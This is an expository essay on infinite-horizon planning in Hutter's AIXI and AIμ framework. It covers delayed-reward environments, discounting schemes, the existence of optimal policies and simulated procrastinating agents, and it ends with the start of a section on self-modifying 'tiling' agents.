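In the environment behind the remark about lazy immortals, an agent that works s days in a row can then take s² days of paid holiday. Each day of paid holiday gives a reward of 1, and every other day, whether work or unearned time off, gives 0.

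AIμ, which is given this rule, has to choose how long to work. After n days, one more day of work earns 2n + 1 more days of holiday, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. The longer the agent has worked, the more it gains by continuing, provided it lives long enough to take the holiday.

Suppose it lives for m days and works on w of them. Its paid holiday cannot exceed w² days, because splitting the work into stretches of a and b days earns only a² + b², which is less than (a + b)². Nor can the holiday exceed the m − w days on which the agent does not work. The first bound rises with w and the second falls, so the best choice is the number s at which they meet:

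s² = m − s, or s + s² = m.

The agent should work for s days without a break and then rest for the remaining s² days. Its lifetime is m = s + s² days, so s = √(m + 1/4) − 1/2, which is a little less than √m when m is large.

| Lifetime m | Days of work | Days of paid holiday | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

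An agent that kept alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would receive a reward on only two thirds of its days, or about 73 out of 110.

The 2000 report already has this environment, but only as a formal rule, without mentioning work or holidays. In it, Hutter also mistakenly gives √(m + 1/4) − 1/2 as the highest possible total, when this is the number of working days. For a lifetime of m = 110, the formula gives 10, but the highest total is 100. The later version has the correct formula.

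With a finite lifetime, the agent behaves sensibly. It works on day k whenever its lifetime is at least k + k² days, so it works on day 10 if its lifetime is at least 110 days and on day 100 if it is at least 10,100. (Some lifetimes leave a day to spare, which the agent spends working if ties go to the first label, because Hutter labels work 0 and rest 1.) Working is therefore the action that stays optimal on every day for arbitrarily large lifetimes m. The agent with an infinite lifetime never takes a holiday, so its total reward is 0. Hutter calls this "obviously the worst possible behavior".

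A finite m still leads to excessive delay if it is far too large. Hutter mentions 2^(2^16), a number with almost 20,000 digits, as an example of a very large lifetime that is simple to describe. With that lifetime, AIμ would work for about 2^32,768 days before its first day off, and no observer could ever distinguish it from the immortal agent. Smaller overestimates also greatly reduce the agent's time off. If a designer sets m to 10,100 but switches the agent off after 110 days, the agent will have worked for 100 days and rested for 10. If m had been set to 110, the agent would have rested for 100 days.

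### A rota with the best possible average

An immortal agent can do well in this environment. Suppose it works one day and rests one, then works two days and rests four, then works three and rests nine, and so on, with n days of work and n² of holiday in round n. After N rounds it has lived for

(1 + 1²) + (2 + 2²) + … + (N + N²) = N(N + 1)(N + 2)/3

days and has been on paid holiday for N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6 of them. Its mean reward is the ratio of the two,

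(2N + 1)/(2N + 4) = 1 − 3/(2N + 4).

This is 0.875 after 10 rounds (385 paid days out of 440) and about 0.985 after 100 rounds (338,350 out of 343,400). Each new stretch of work lowers the mean for a while, but N + 1 days of work are a shrinking fraction of the roughly N³/3 days already lived, so the limit average exists and equals 1. No policy can do better, because no day gives more than 1.

So a policy with the best possible average exists, and the problem comes from taking the limit of finite plans. Each plan is optimal for its finite lifetime, and the plans' mean rewards approach 1 as the lifetime grows, but the plans converge to a policy whose mean reward is 0. In the terms of the 1960s theory, an agent that follows this limit policy works forever, always able to achieve the best average but never doing so.

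The growing rota is not optimal for every finite lifetime. An agent that knew it had 440 days would work for 21 and rest for 419, which gives 34 more paid days than the rota. Over 343,400 days, the rota gives 4,464 fewer paid days than the best plan for that lifetime. The gap grows in days but shrinks from about 8% of the agent's life to 1.3%, and only the percentage affects the limit average.

The stretches of work must also keep growing. An agent that always works n days and then rests n² gets a limit average of n/(n + 1), or 10/11 if n is 10. No value of n is best, since a larger n always gives a higher average. But the stretches must not grow too fast. If each stretch of work lasted as long as the agent's whole life so far, each stretch would halve the mean, and the limit average would not exist.

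### The improving button in 2006

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter replaced the holiday rule with the improving button and cited the earlier example as the same phenomenon. The two cases look alike because in both, the time to collect the reward gets later without limit as m grows.

But the holiday environment has a best policy, the growing rota, which the limit does not produce. A better way of taking the limit could lead an agent to that policy, but it would not help with the improving button, because there is no best time to press it.

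The 2006 paper measures performance by the total reward "or equivalently the average reward". The two are equivalent for any fixed lifetime m, since dividing every total by m does not change which is largest. The equivalence fails as m goes to infinity, because a single payment adds nothing to the limit of the average. The claim that the immortal agent throws away a value close to 1 is therefore about the total reward.

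### A button that keeps paying

The average does register the loss with the version of the button that pays 1 − 1/k in every cycle after a press in cycle k. An agent with a lifetime of m collects m − k payments, so its mean reward is

(1 − 1/k)(1 − k/m) = 1 + 1/m − (1/k + k/m).

Pressing early makes every reward smaller, a loss of 1/k, and pressing late leaves fewer rewards, a loss of k/m, where k is the cycle in which the agent presses and m is its lifetime in cycles. The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, at k = √m. With a lifetime of 100 cycles, the agent should press in cycle 10, for a mean reward of 0.81. With 10,000 cycles, it should press in cycle 100, for a mean of about 0.98.

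As m grows, the best time to press gets later without bound, and the limiting agent never presses. The calculation is much like the one for holidays: in both cases, for a given m, the agent should invest for about √m cycles and then collect, and its mean reward approaches 1 as m grows.

The infinite-horizon button problem differs from the holiday-maker's because pressing the button is final and fixes the limit average reward below 1. The holiday-maker can go back to work, work longer to earn a longer holiday, and repeat this as often as it likes, so it can collect rewards along the way without giving up better ones later.

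For both agents, no finite delay lowers the limit average. Hutter makes this point in the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using the terms exploration (trying things out to learn about the environment) and exploitation (using what one has learned to collect reward). With an infinite horizon, the agent can put off exploitation indefinitely, because no finite amount of exploration lowers the value. The same reasoning applies to an agent with nothing left to learn, such as AIμ in these examples.

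### Looking only a few cycles ahead

Designers of game-playing programs avoid planning over long or infinite lifetimes. A chess program, for example, may search only a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Hutter considered agents that plan this way. In each cycle, such an agent maximizes the reward over the next h cycles, so its horizon moves forward by one cycle every time it acts.

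The original button gives its reward once. With a horizon of two cycles, the agent never presses it, like the agent in *Time Consistent Discounting* that cares only about the current step and the next. With a horizon of h = 100, the agent also waits forever, because it plans in cycle 1 to press in cycle 100, then in cycle 2 to press in cycle 101, and so on. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 cycles would make the same first plan and carry it out.

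Unlike an undiscounted agent with an infinite lifetime, this agent keeps changing its plan. It could therefore do better by committing to its first plan, which is worth 0.99 for a horizon of 100.

If the button keeps giving rewards after it is pressed, the short-sighted agent does press it. With a horizon of 100 cycles, pressing in cycle k brings 99 rewards of 1 − 1/k within the horizon, and pressing one cycle later brings 98 slightly larger ones. Pressing now is better once k² exceeds 99, so the agent presses in cycle 10 and receives 0.9 in every cycle after that.

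The holiday environment gives a similar result. After ten days of work in a row, the agent can fill its whole 100-cycle horizon with paid holiday, so it has no reason to work an eleventh day. Because it never works more than ten days in a row, each day of work earns at most ten days of holiday, and its long-run average reward cannot exceed 10/11. A moving horizon thus stops the waiting only when delay reduces the reward within the horizon, and even then the agent misses the best possible average.

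### Whether AIXI fails too

AIXI, unlike AIμ, would first have to discover the holiday rule. Hutter expected it to try both working and taking holidays until the simplest rules that fit its experience dominated its mixture. It would then behave like AIμ and work forever.

In 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXI with an infinite lifetime fails in this environment, just as AIμ does. In the later version, he wrote that it "(probably) fails". The 2000 report also offered the consolation that no system can be better than AIμ, a remark the later version omits. It is true for any finite lifetime but false for an infinite one, because an agent that follows the growing rota has a limit average of 1, while AIμ has 0.

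The word "probably" is needed because AIXI may not explore enough to learn the rule. AIXI's initial beliefs depend on the lengths of programs, which in turn depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes unlucky or adversarial choices that make AIXI "misbehave drastically". With such a machine, AIXI might never discover how holidays work. It could still end up with almost no reward, but because of its beliefs rather than its infinite lifetime.

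Hutter raised another difficulty in 2000. His proof that AIXI's mixture comes to predict the true environment well covered only stretches of future much shorter than the agent's past, and an infinite horizon is never that short. He guessed that errors about the distant future would act like random disturbances, with less and less influence on the present action. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports that the predictions do converge even for an unbounded horizon, although convergence can be slow. But better predictions do not prevent endless delay, because an agent can predict the holiday rule perfectly and still never stop working.

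### Hutter's conjecture

Hutter thought that the choice of m might matter little as long as m is large and simple, or that it might become a central topic for planning in any AI system. He conjectured that AIXI with an infinite lifetime behaves correctly in every "weakly separable" environment, and added that a proof would probably be instructive. In the 2000 version he also supposed that AIXI's action in each cycle converges as m grows, so that the naive limit exists.

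Separability is his general name for a family of conditions on environments. Independent episodes, like the chess games, are a strong form. The weak forms include the following:

- In a *farsighted* environment, the best action in each cycle settles down as m grows.
- In an *asymptotically learnable* one, the share of cycles in which AIXI acts differently from AIμ shrinks to zero.
- A *relevant* environment is one that matters for AI, a condition to which he gives no formal definition.

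He warns that he uses the terms "weakly" and "strongly" separable in a qualitative sense.

The holiday environment tests the conjecture. Hutter suggests that the conjecture does not cover it because it is "highly nonlocal in time" and so may violate one of the weak conditions. The agent's early choices do affect its rewards months later. If it works for the first ten days, day 110 is a paid holiday, but if it rests on day 1 and works for the next nine, its holiday ends on day 91.

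It is harder to say which condition the environment violates. In 2000, Hutter gave it as an example of an environment that is not farsighted, but in the later version he calls it farsighted. The later version is right by his definition, because the best action on any given day settles on working as the horizon grows. The environment is also asymptotically learnable if AIXI learns the rule and then works forever, because it then acts exactly as AIμ does. This condition only compares AIXI with AIμ, so it cannot detect a fault they share.

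The remaining candidates include relevance and forgetfulness. Forgetfulness, also on his list, means that the distant past stops affecting what happens next. Until someone specifies which conditions weak separability requires, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not weakly separable, so a critic cannot refute the conjecture.

Hutter also claimed that AIXI with an infinite lifetime can asymptotically learn every relevant problem, though he allowed that some strange environments might be exceptions. Later results give reason for caution about such general claims. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak standard for an agent becoming optimal over time. They prove that no agent meets the strong standard and that some agents, none of them computable, meet the weak one under certain discounts. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal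 Artificial Intelligence*, clarifies that the negative result applies to deterministic agents and presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard by randomizing. These results do not settle Hutter's claim, which covers only some environments and uses no discount.

In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter still expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including m, but wrote that nobody had proved this. He ranked this problem last of the 28 on his list by importance and interest. Letting m go to infinity is safe for some special classes of environment, but AIXI's universal mixture belongs to none of them. Hutter also listed the analysis of AIXI in farsighted and similar environments as unfinished work.

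The theory has since moved to definitions in which the question does not arise. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cover two decades of progress in a textbook. Catt includes an adapted version of its first chapter, which defines the value at time t as

(1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …], with Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …,

and AIXI as the agent that maximizes this value in its mixture of environments. The sum runs over an infinite future without any lifetime m, and dividing by Γₜ makes the value a weighted average of future rewards. This definition neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, and it leaves open whether the undiscounted AIXI would really work forever. Instead, it replaces the choice of m with the choice of a discount.

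## When undiscounted value exists and what discounting repairs, 2002–2025

Discounting gives some cycles more weight than others. A designer who wants every cycle to count equally may therefore prefer the limit average, but the limit does not always exist.

### Averages that never settle

In Hutter's sequence, rewards alternate between 1 and 0 in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cycles, and the mean reward keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose an agent can choose this stream or a steady reward of 1/2 per cycle. With a lifetime of 31 cycles, it should choose the alternating stream, which totals 21 against 15.5. With 63 cycles, it should choose the steady stream, which totals 31.5 while the alternating one still totals 21. With 127 cycles, the alternating stream is ahead again, with 85 against 63.5. The better choice keeps switching as the lifetime grows, so no lifetime is long enough to determine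 which stream is better from then on.

A designer can still assign the stream a single number by using either the lower or the upper limit of its mean reward. The lower limit is the level the mean keeps falling to, here 1/3, and the upper limit is the level it keeps rising to, here 2/3. An agent that maximizes the lower limit chooses the steady 1/2, while one that maximizes the upper limit chooses the swinging stream. The lower limit reflects only a policy's worst periods and the upper limit only its best, however rare these are. In the work-and-holiday environment, for example, an agent scores 1 by the upper limit and 0 by the lower if each stretch of work lasts as many days as the square of its age in days when the stretch begins.

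Maximizing either limit can make an agent reverse its preference after a coin toss, whatever the result. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the agent gets the swinging stream or its mirror image, with the 1s and 0s exchanged. Before the toss, the expected reward is 1/2 in every cycle, so the limit average is 1/2. After the toss, the lower limit is 1/3 and the upper limit is 2/3, whichever stream the agent gets. An agent that maximizes the lower limit would therefore refuse a steady 0.4 before the toss and accept it afterwards. An agent that maximizes the upper limit would accept a steady 0.6 before the toss and want to give it back afterwards.

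Neither limit helps with the buttons, because every button policy already has a well-defined value.

### Discounted value in old age

With bounded rewards and a summable discount, the value of a policy always exists. Hutter introduced a form of this value for general discounts in 2002, and his 2006 paper compares it with average reward. Vₖ is the discounted value of the rewards from cycle k onward, divided by the total weight of those cycles. As k grows, Vₖ gives the value of the future to an increasingly old agent.

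Hutter proved that if the discounted value Vₖ and the average reward both have limits, the two limits are equal. This holds for every bounded sequence of rewards and every summable discount whose weights never increase from one cycle to the next. If the weights can increase, the limits can differ. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount gives no weight to the cycles with reward 1, the discounted value is always 0, but the average reward tends to 1/2.

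But one limit can exist without the other. When rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount is geometric with γ = 0.9, the average reward settles at 1/2, but Vₖ alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. If the 1s and 0s instead come in alternating runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and more cycles, the average still settles at 1/2, but the geometric value eventually swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This happens because, at the start of a long run, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards after it.

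The relation between the limit of the average and the limit of Vₖ depends on how the agent's effective horizon changes with age. Hutter defines this horizon as the number of cycles ahead that contain half of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.95, it is about 14 cycles at any age. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), an agent in cycle k has a horizon of exactly k cycles. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for Vₖ. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a limit for Vₖ guarantees a limit for the average.

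The weights 1/(k(k+1)) meet both conditions, so Vₖ cannot converge on a stream whose average does not converge. On the doubling runs, Vₖ also swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but it is highest at the start of a run of 1s, when the past average is lowest. With a discount that falls more slowly, such as 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, so it spans more and more runs and Vₖ converges to 1/2.

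The theorem is about a fixed stream of rewards, so it does not imply that an agent maximizing the average acts like one maximizing discounted value. If the button is pressed in cycle k, it pays 1 − 1/k in every later cycle. Both limits then equal 1 − 1/k, so a later press is always better by either one. A discounting agent does not delay forever because it maximizes discounted value from the present cycle onward, and the cycles without reward before the press reduce that value.

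### Utility without an upper bound

These results all assume bounded rewards. Without a bound, a universal agent may have no expected utilities to compare, as de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009). The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
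- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
- Utility has no upper bound, and a program can confirm this by finding, for any number N, a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least N.

De Blanc considers the second assumption the most open to question. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

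The argument uses the very large numbers that short programs can print. Let B(n) be the largest number printed by any of the first n programs that halt. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number N, de Blanc constructs an environment that first repeats everything the agent has perceived so far and then gives it perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least N. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, while their utilities grow like B. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many of them, so the sum that defines expected utility has no finite value.

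The agent's actions have no effect on these environments, so the problem affects every policy equally. If utility is unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

De Blanc lists several ways to make expected utility converge. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than perceptions. Some uncomputable utility functions also work. The simplest solution is to bound utility, which guarantees convergence. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, in a closely related setting, expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

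Undiscounted total reward cannot rank AIXI's policies, because the expected total is infinite for every one. AIXI's mixture assigns positive weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, and this environment alone makes the expected total infinite. A summable discount keeps the total finite.

Unbounded utility also causes problems when the agent knows its environment. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, looks for situations in which a highly capable system might still make obviously bad choices. In one, a reservoir of utility doubles at every step, and the agent can either tap the whole reservoir or give up a fixed amount to maintain it for another step.

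If the reservoir holds 2ᵏ in cycle k and upkeep subtracts 1 for each cycle of waiting, tapping it in cycle k gives 2ᵏ − (k − 1), which is 2 in cycle 1 and 1,015 in cycle 10. Waiting one more cycle always adds 2ᵏ − 1, so an agent that compares only these totals never taps the reservoir and loses 1 every cycle forever. This is worse than the improving button in two respects. An agent that waits forever loses without limit instead of ending with 0, and because the possible gains have no upper bound, every policy can be beaten by any fixed amount.

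Discounting does not necessarily help here. With γ = 0.9, the weighted value of the reservoir still grows by a factor of 1.8 per cycle, and only a γ below 1/2 makes it shrink. Casper points out that, in general, value fails to converge when expected rewards grow faster than the discount reduces them. In another of his examples, an agent starts with 2 and can keep flipping a coin. Heads multiplies its winnings by more than two, while tails on flip k wipes them out and costs it a further k. If heads triples the winnings, the first flip has an expected result of 2.5, against 2 for quitting. Later flips look better still, but an agent that never quits is certain to lose.

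### Why a best policy exists under a discount

Leike gives three conditions that together guarantee an optimal policy in every environment: rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many actions and possible percepts (each an observation together with a reward), and the discount is summable. The guarantee comes from a theorem that Lattimore and Hutter published in 2014.

The set of policies is compact, which means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between two policies as e^(−T), where T is the first cycle in which the policies can act differently, so two policies are close if they agree for a long time. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act in cycle 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence must agree in that cycle. Among those, infinitely many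 must also agree in cycle 2, and so on for every later cycle. The actions on which they agree in each cycle make up the limit policy.

The value of a policy is also continuous. If two policies agree before cycle m, their rewards can differ only from cycle m on, so their values differ by at most the share of the total weight that comes from those cycles. With γ = 0.99, two policies that agree for the first 1,000 cycles differ in value by less than 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

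Some sequence of policies has values that approach the optimal value. The policy space is compact, so a subsequence converges to a limit policy. Value is continuous in the policy, so the limit policy's value is the limit of the subsequence's values. That limit is the optimal value, so the limit policy attains it.

For the undiscounted improving button, the first half of this argument works. The policy of pressing in cycle k matches never pressing until cycle k, so these policies converge to never pressing as k grows. The second half fails because the values of these policies approach 1, but never pressing has value 0. Wyeth and Hutter use this button to warn that a well-defined utility function may have no optimal policy if it is not continuous.

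Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. The value of the constant button has the same kind of jump, from 1 to 0, yet pressing in any cycle is optimal. A jump in the other direction doesn't rule out a best policy either. When an agent can put off a fine forever, the policies of paying later and later converge to never paying, which is better than any of them. The proof requires only that the limit policy be no worse than the policies that converge to it.

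Discounting does not guarantee an optimal policy unless the other conditions also hold. Suppose an agent names any positive whole number n in cycle 1 and immediately receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. A larger number always earns more, so no choice is best, and discounting doesn't help because the reward isn't delayed. Compactness fails here because the agent has infinitely many actions. Leike suggests studying whether weaker conditions, such as a compact set of actions, could still guarantee optimal or nearly optimal policies.

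Under all three conditions, the limit of good finite plans is a good infinite plan. An agent that ignores everything from cycle m on can lose at most the share of the weight on those cycles, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The values of optimal plans for longer and longer lifetimes therefore approach the optimal value, and by continuity any policy to which these plans converge attains it.

### How long a discounting agent waits

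A geometric discount gives a press of the improving button in cycle k a weighted value of

γᵏ(1 − 1/k).

Waiting until cycle k + 1 multiplies this by γ for the delay and raises the payment from (k − 1)/k to k/(k + 1). From cycle 2 onward, waiting is better when

γ · k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k.

Multiplying both sides by k(k + 1) gives γk² > k² − 1, or

k² < 1/(1 − γ).

The agent waits as long as the square of the cycle number is below 1/(1 − γ) and then presses. If the square equals 1/(1 − γ), pressing now and pressing in the next cycle are equally good. The condition also gives the right answer in cycle 1, when a press pays nothing.

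| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Agent presses in cycle | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 (tied with 11) | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 (tied with 101) | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (tied with 1,001) | 0.999 |

The rewards in the last column are for an agent that presses in the earlier cycle when two cycles are tied. A geometric discount reduces a reward by the same factor for each cycle of delay, no matter when the agent compares its options. An agent that plans in cycle 1 to press in cycle 10 therefore still wants to press when cycle 10 comes.

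The rule is the same for the button that keeps paying. The weighted sum of all payments after a press in cycle k is

(1 − 1/k) · γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ),

which is the weighted value of a single payment multiplied by a constant. An undiscounted agent with a lifetime of m cycles should press that button around cycle √m. For a discounting agent, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of m.

Each agent in the table does well, and more patient agents receive larger rewards. But in any given cycle k, every agent with γ above 1 − 1/k² waits. As γ approaches 1, the agents' policies therefore converge to waiting forever, which yields no reward. Discounting makes the value continuous for each fixed γ, but the discontinuity returns in the limit as γ approaches 1.

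Hutter warns that this limit policy, like the one for growing lifetimes, can perform very poorly. A designer must then choose a γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter asks how. Another approach is to use what he calls higher-order terms, which distinguish between policies with the same long-run average. With these terms, a designer would rank pressing the original button above never pressing it, since both have a limit average of 0 but only pressing earns a reward. The designer still could not find the best cycle in which to press, because there is none.

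### Is the discount arbitrary?

One objection to discounting is that it solves the problem by adding a preference the designer didn't have. The designer wanted a reward in cycle 1,000 to count as much as one in cycle 1, for much the same reason that Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyment. Nothing about the button determines what γ should be, yet the agent gets 0.90 if γ is 0.99 and 0.99 if γ is 0.9999.

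Hutter accepts much of this objection for geometric discounting. He calls its apparent freedom from an arbitrary lifetime or horizon "an illusion", because rewards beyond the effective horizon hardly count. Every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Discounting at a fixed rate can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. With any discount factor γ below 1, even an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs may settle on the worse machine for good. After some bad luck with the better machine, the agent expects a lower payout from trying it again, and the discounted benefit of what it might learn is too small to make up the difference.

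Hutter proposes letting the weights fall as a power of the cycle number, and he recommends 1/k². The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number of cycles in advance. The agent also keeps to its plans, because the weight of each cycle is fixed from the start. Since the horizon grows without limit, trying an uncertain slot machine again eventually becomes worthwhile. Hutter reports that agents with this discount eventually learn to do as well as an agent that knew the machines' payouts from the start.

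The improving button shows a drawback of this solution. With weights of 1/k², a press in cycle k is worth (k − 1)/k³, which is 0.125 in cycle 2 and 0.074 in cycle 3. The agent therefore presses in cycle 2 and gets 1/2, because its horizon at that age is only about two cycles. It would become more patient later, but by then it has already pressed, and a press is final. A horizon that grows with age helps most when the agent can still correct its early choices.

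The designer also chooses the agent's starting age. Suppose the designer uses the similar weights 1/(k(k + 1)) but treats the agent as 999 cycles old when it is switched on, so its first cycle gets the weight that cycle 1,000 would normally get. Its horizon is then 1,000 cycles from the beginning. This agent waits until cycle 23 and gets about 0.96.

The exponent also affects how long an agent waits. On the button that keeps giving rewards, an agent with weights of 1/k² presses in one of the first few cycles, while one with weights of k^(−1.01) waits until around cycle 100. Hutter's proposal removes the need to name a fixed number of cycles, which answers the narrow form of the objection. But like every summable discount, it still requires a judgment about how much early rewards matter compared with late ones, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot have a finite sum.

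### Delay in simulated agents

An agent can also delay because it keeps revising its plans, as Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues found in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017). Their agent ran in AIXIjs, a simulator for universal agents, and approximated AIμ by sampling possible futures, usually up to ten cycles ahead.

In each cycle, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or move one step along a chain. The first five steps of the chain gave no reward and the sixth gave 1,000. Taking the small reward sent the agent back to the start of the chain. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always followed the chain collected 33,000, and one that always took the small reward collected 792. The researchers also recorded the agent's plan in every cycle and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one cycle earlier.

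The experiments with geometric discounting used values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Agents with γ of 0.4 or less always took the small reward, those with γ of 0.6 or more always followed the chain, and the agent with γ = 0.5 wavered between the two. None of these runs had any inconsistent actions.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d cycles away had a weight of 1/(1 + κd), and Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1.0 to 3.0. They describe the agent at κ = 1.8 as "eternally procrastinating", and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. In every cycle it planned to take the small reward once more and then follow the chain to the large one. It made the same plan again in the next cycle, so it never started along the chain, and its total reward was 792.

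This agent could have collected the large reward by keeping to its plan, but an undiscounted agent facing the improving button has no best plan.

However, the published settings do not fully explain the result. At κ = 1.8, the large reward is worth 1,000/10 = 100 if the agent sets out at once and about 85 if it sets out one cycle later. The small reward of 4 does not make up the difference, so an agent that calculated exactly would set out at once. The approximate search, or some other detail of the program, probably contributed to the delay. The run illustrates how constant replanning can postpone a reward forever, but it is weak evidence that this particular discount causes the behaviour.

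The run with γ = 1.0 had no discount, and the agent did not procrastinate, but it looked only ten cycles ahead, so its horizon was not infinite. Over those ten cycles, starting the chain at once was no better than waiting one cycle. Following the chain and then taking four small rewards gives a total of 1,016, and so does taking one small reward, following the chain and then taking three more. An exact ten-cycle planner that broke this tie in favour of the small reward would have faced the same tie every cycle and never started the chain, like an agent that always waits at the constant button.

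Lamont and colleagues also tested a power discount with weights of t^(−1.01), where t is the cycle number. That agent took small rewards for about 100 cycles, then followed the chain occasionally, and finally followed it all the time, earning a total reward of 15,412. It took no inconsistent actions. An exact planner with these weights would have followed the chain from the start, so here too the search must have contributed to the delay. The run still shows a pattern that Hutter's growing horizon can produce, in which an agent becomes farsighted only after giving up much of what it could have earned. The loss was temporary in this environment because the agent could start along the chain at any time.

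### Histories that end

Discounting makes the infinite sum of rewards finite, but it does not determine how to count rewards in a history that stops. AIXI's mixture includes programs that eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that two definitions of infinite-horizon value treat this missing probability differently.

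The iterative definition sums the total discounted reward of every history that reaches cycle m, weighted by the history's probability, and then lets m grow. A history that ends in cycle 10 is included for every m up to 10 and then drops out, along with all its rewards, so only histories that go on forever count in the limit. The recursive definition adds each reward when the agent receives it, weighted by the probability of reaching it, so the reward still counts if the history later ends.

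The two definitions can lead an agent to choose different actions. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no more rewards. The iterative definition assigns the first action a value of 0, so an agent using it takes the 0.01. An agent using the recursive definition takes the reward of 1, as one would expect of an agent that maximizes expected reward.

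Here too, a limit of finite calculations gives the wrong answer for an infinite life, this time despite the discount. If the environment is a true probability distribution, with no missing probability, the definitions agree. The difference therefore affects AIXI but not AIμ in such an environment.

Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive definition mainly because it lets a program approximate AIXI with an infinite horizon. For any ε > 0, a program can find the actions of some ε-optimal version in the limit, which means that it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Under the iterative definition, this is impossible for some choices of the universal machine and ε.

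In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter addressed a more general form of the question by replacing AIXI's discounted rewards with any continuous utility function. Either the function must assign a utility to histories that end, or the agent needs another way to handle the missing probability. They consider two interpretations of this missing probability, that the agent may die or that its hypotheses may fail to predict what comes next.

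In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, with probability 1/2 nothing follows, not even the reward. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is the better choice.

If the missing probability represents ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter have the agent assume the worst continuation that its set of possible rewards allows. The only rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. The discounted value exists under both interpretations, but the agent's choice depends on which one the designer adopts.

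## Agents that trust their successors, 2013–2014

AIμ and AIXI plan their whole future with one fixed rule. When either agent calculates the value of waiting, it assumes that it will also choose the best action in every later cycle. This assumption is safe in Hutter's set-up because the environment only exchanges actions, observations and rewards with the agent and cannot change its program. But a real machine is part of the world it acts on. People may alter its program, and the machine may alter it too, for example to run on many computers at once.

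Fallenstein and Soares therefore start from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment, so its present action affects the program that makes the next decision. The agent must predict whether this successor will choose well, using the same methods it uses to predict anything else. Even if it leaves its code unchanged, so that its successor is an exact copy, it still has to justify relying on the copy.

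Hutter's backward calculation avoids the question by working out every later choice before the present one. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a later workshop, points out that an agent with limited computing power cannot plan this way and must be able to act before deciding what it will do later. It also cannot predict each move of a successor that reasons better than it does, but it can reason about how the successor chooses. For instance, it might know that the successor never acts without a proof that the action is safe.

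### Acting only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents of this kind, which they called tiling agents, in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The name refers to a repeating pattern of tiles, because each agent approves the construction of another much like itself.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the draft, explains the interest in proof. An agent may rewrite itself many times, and a small independent risk at each rewrite adds up. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves such a risk every time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, another rewrite adds no new risk. The post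 also notes that a machine's early rewrites take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to be useful.

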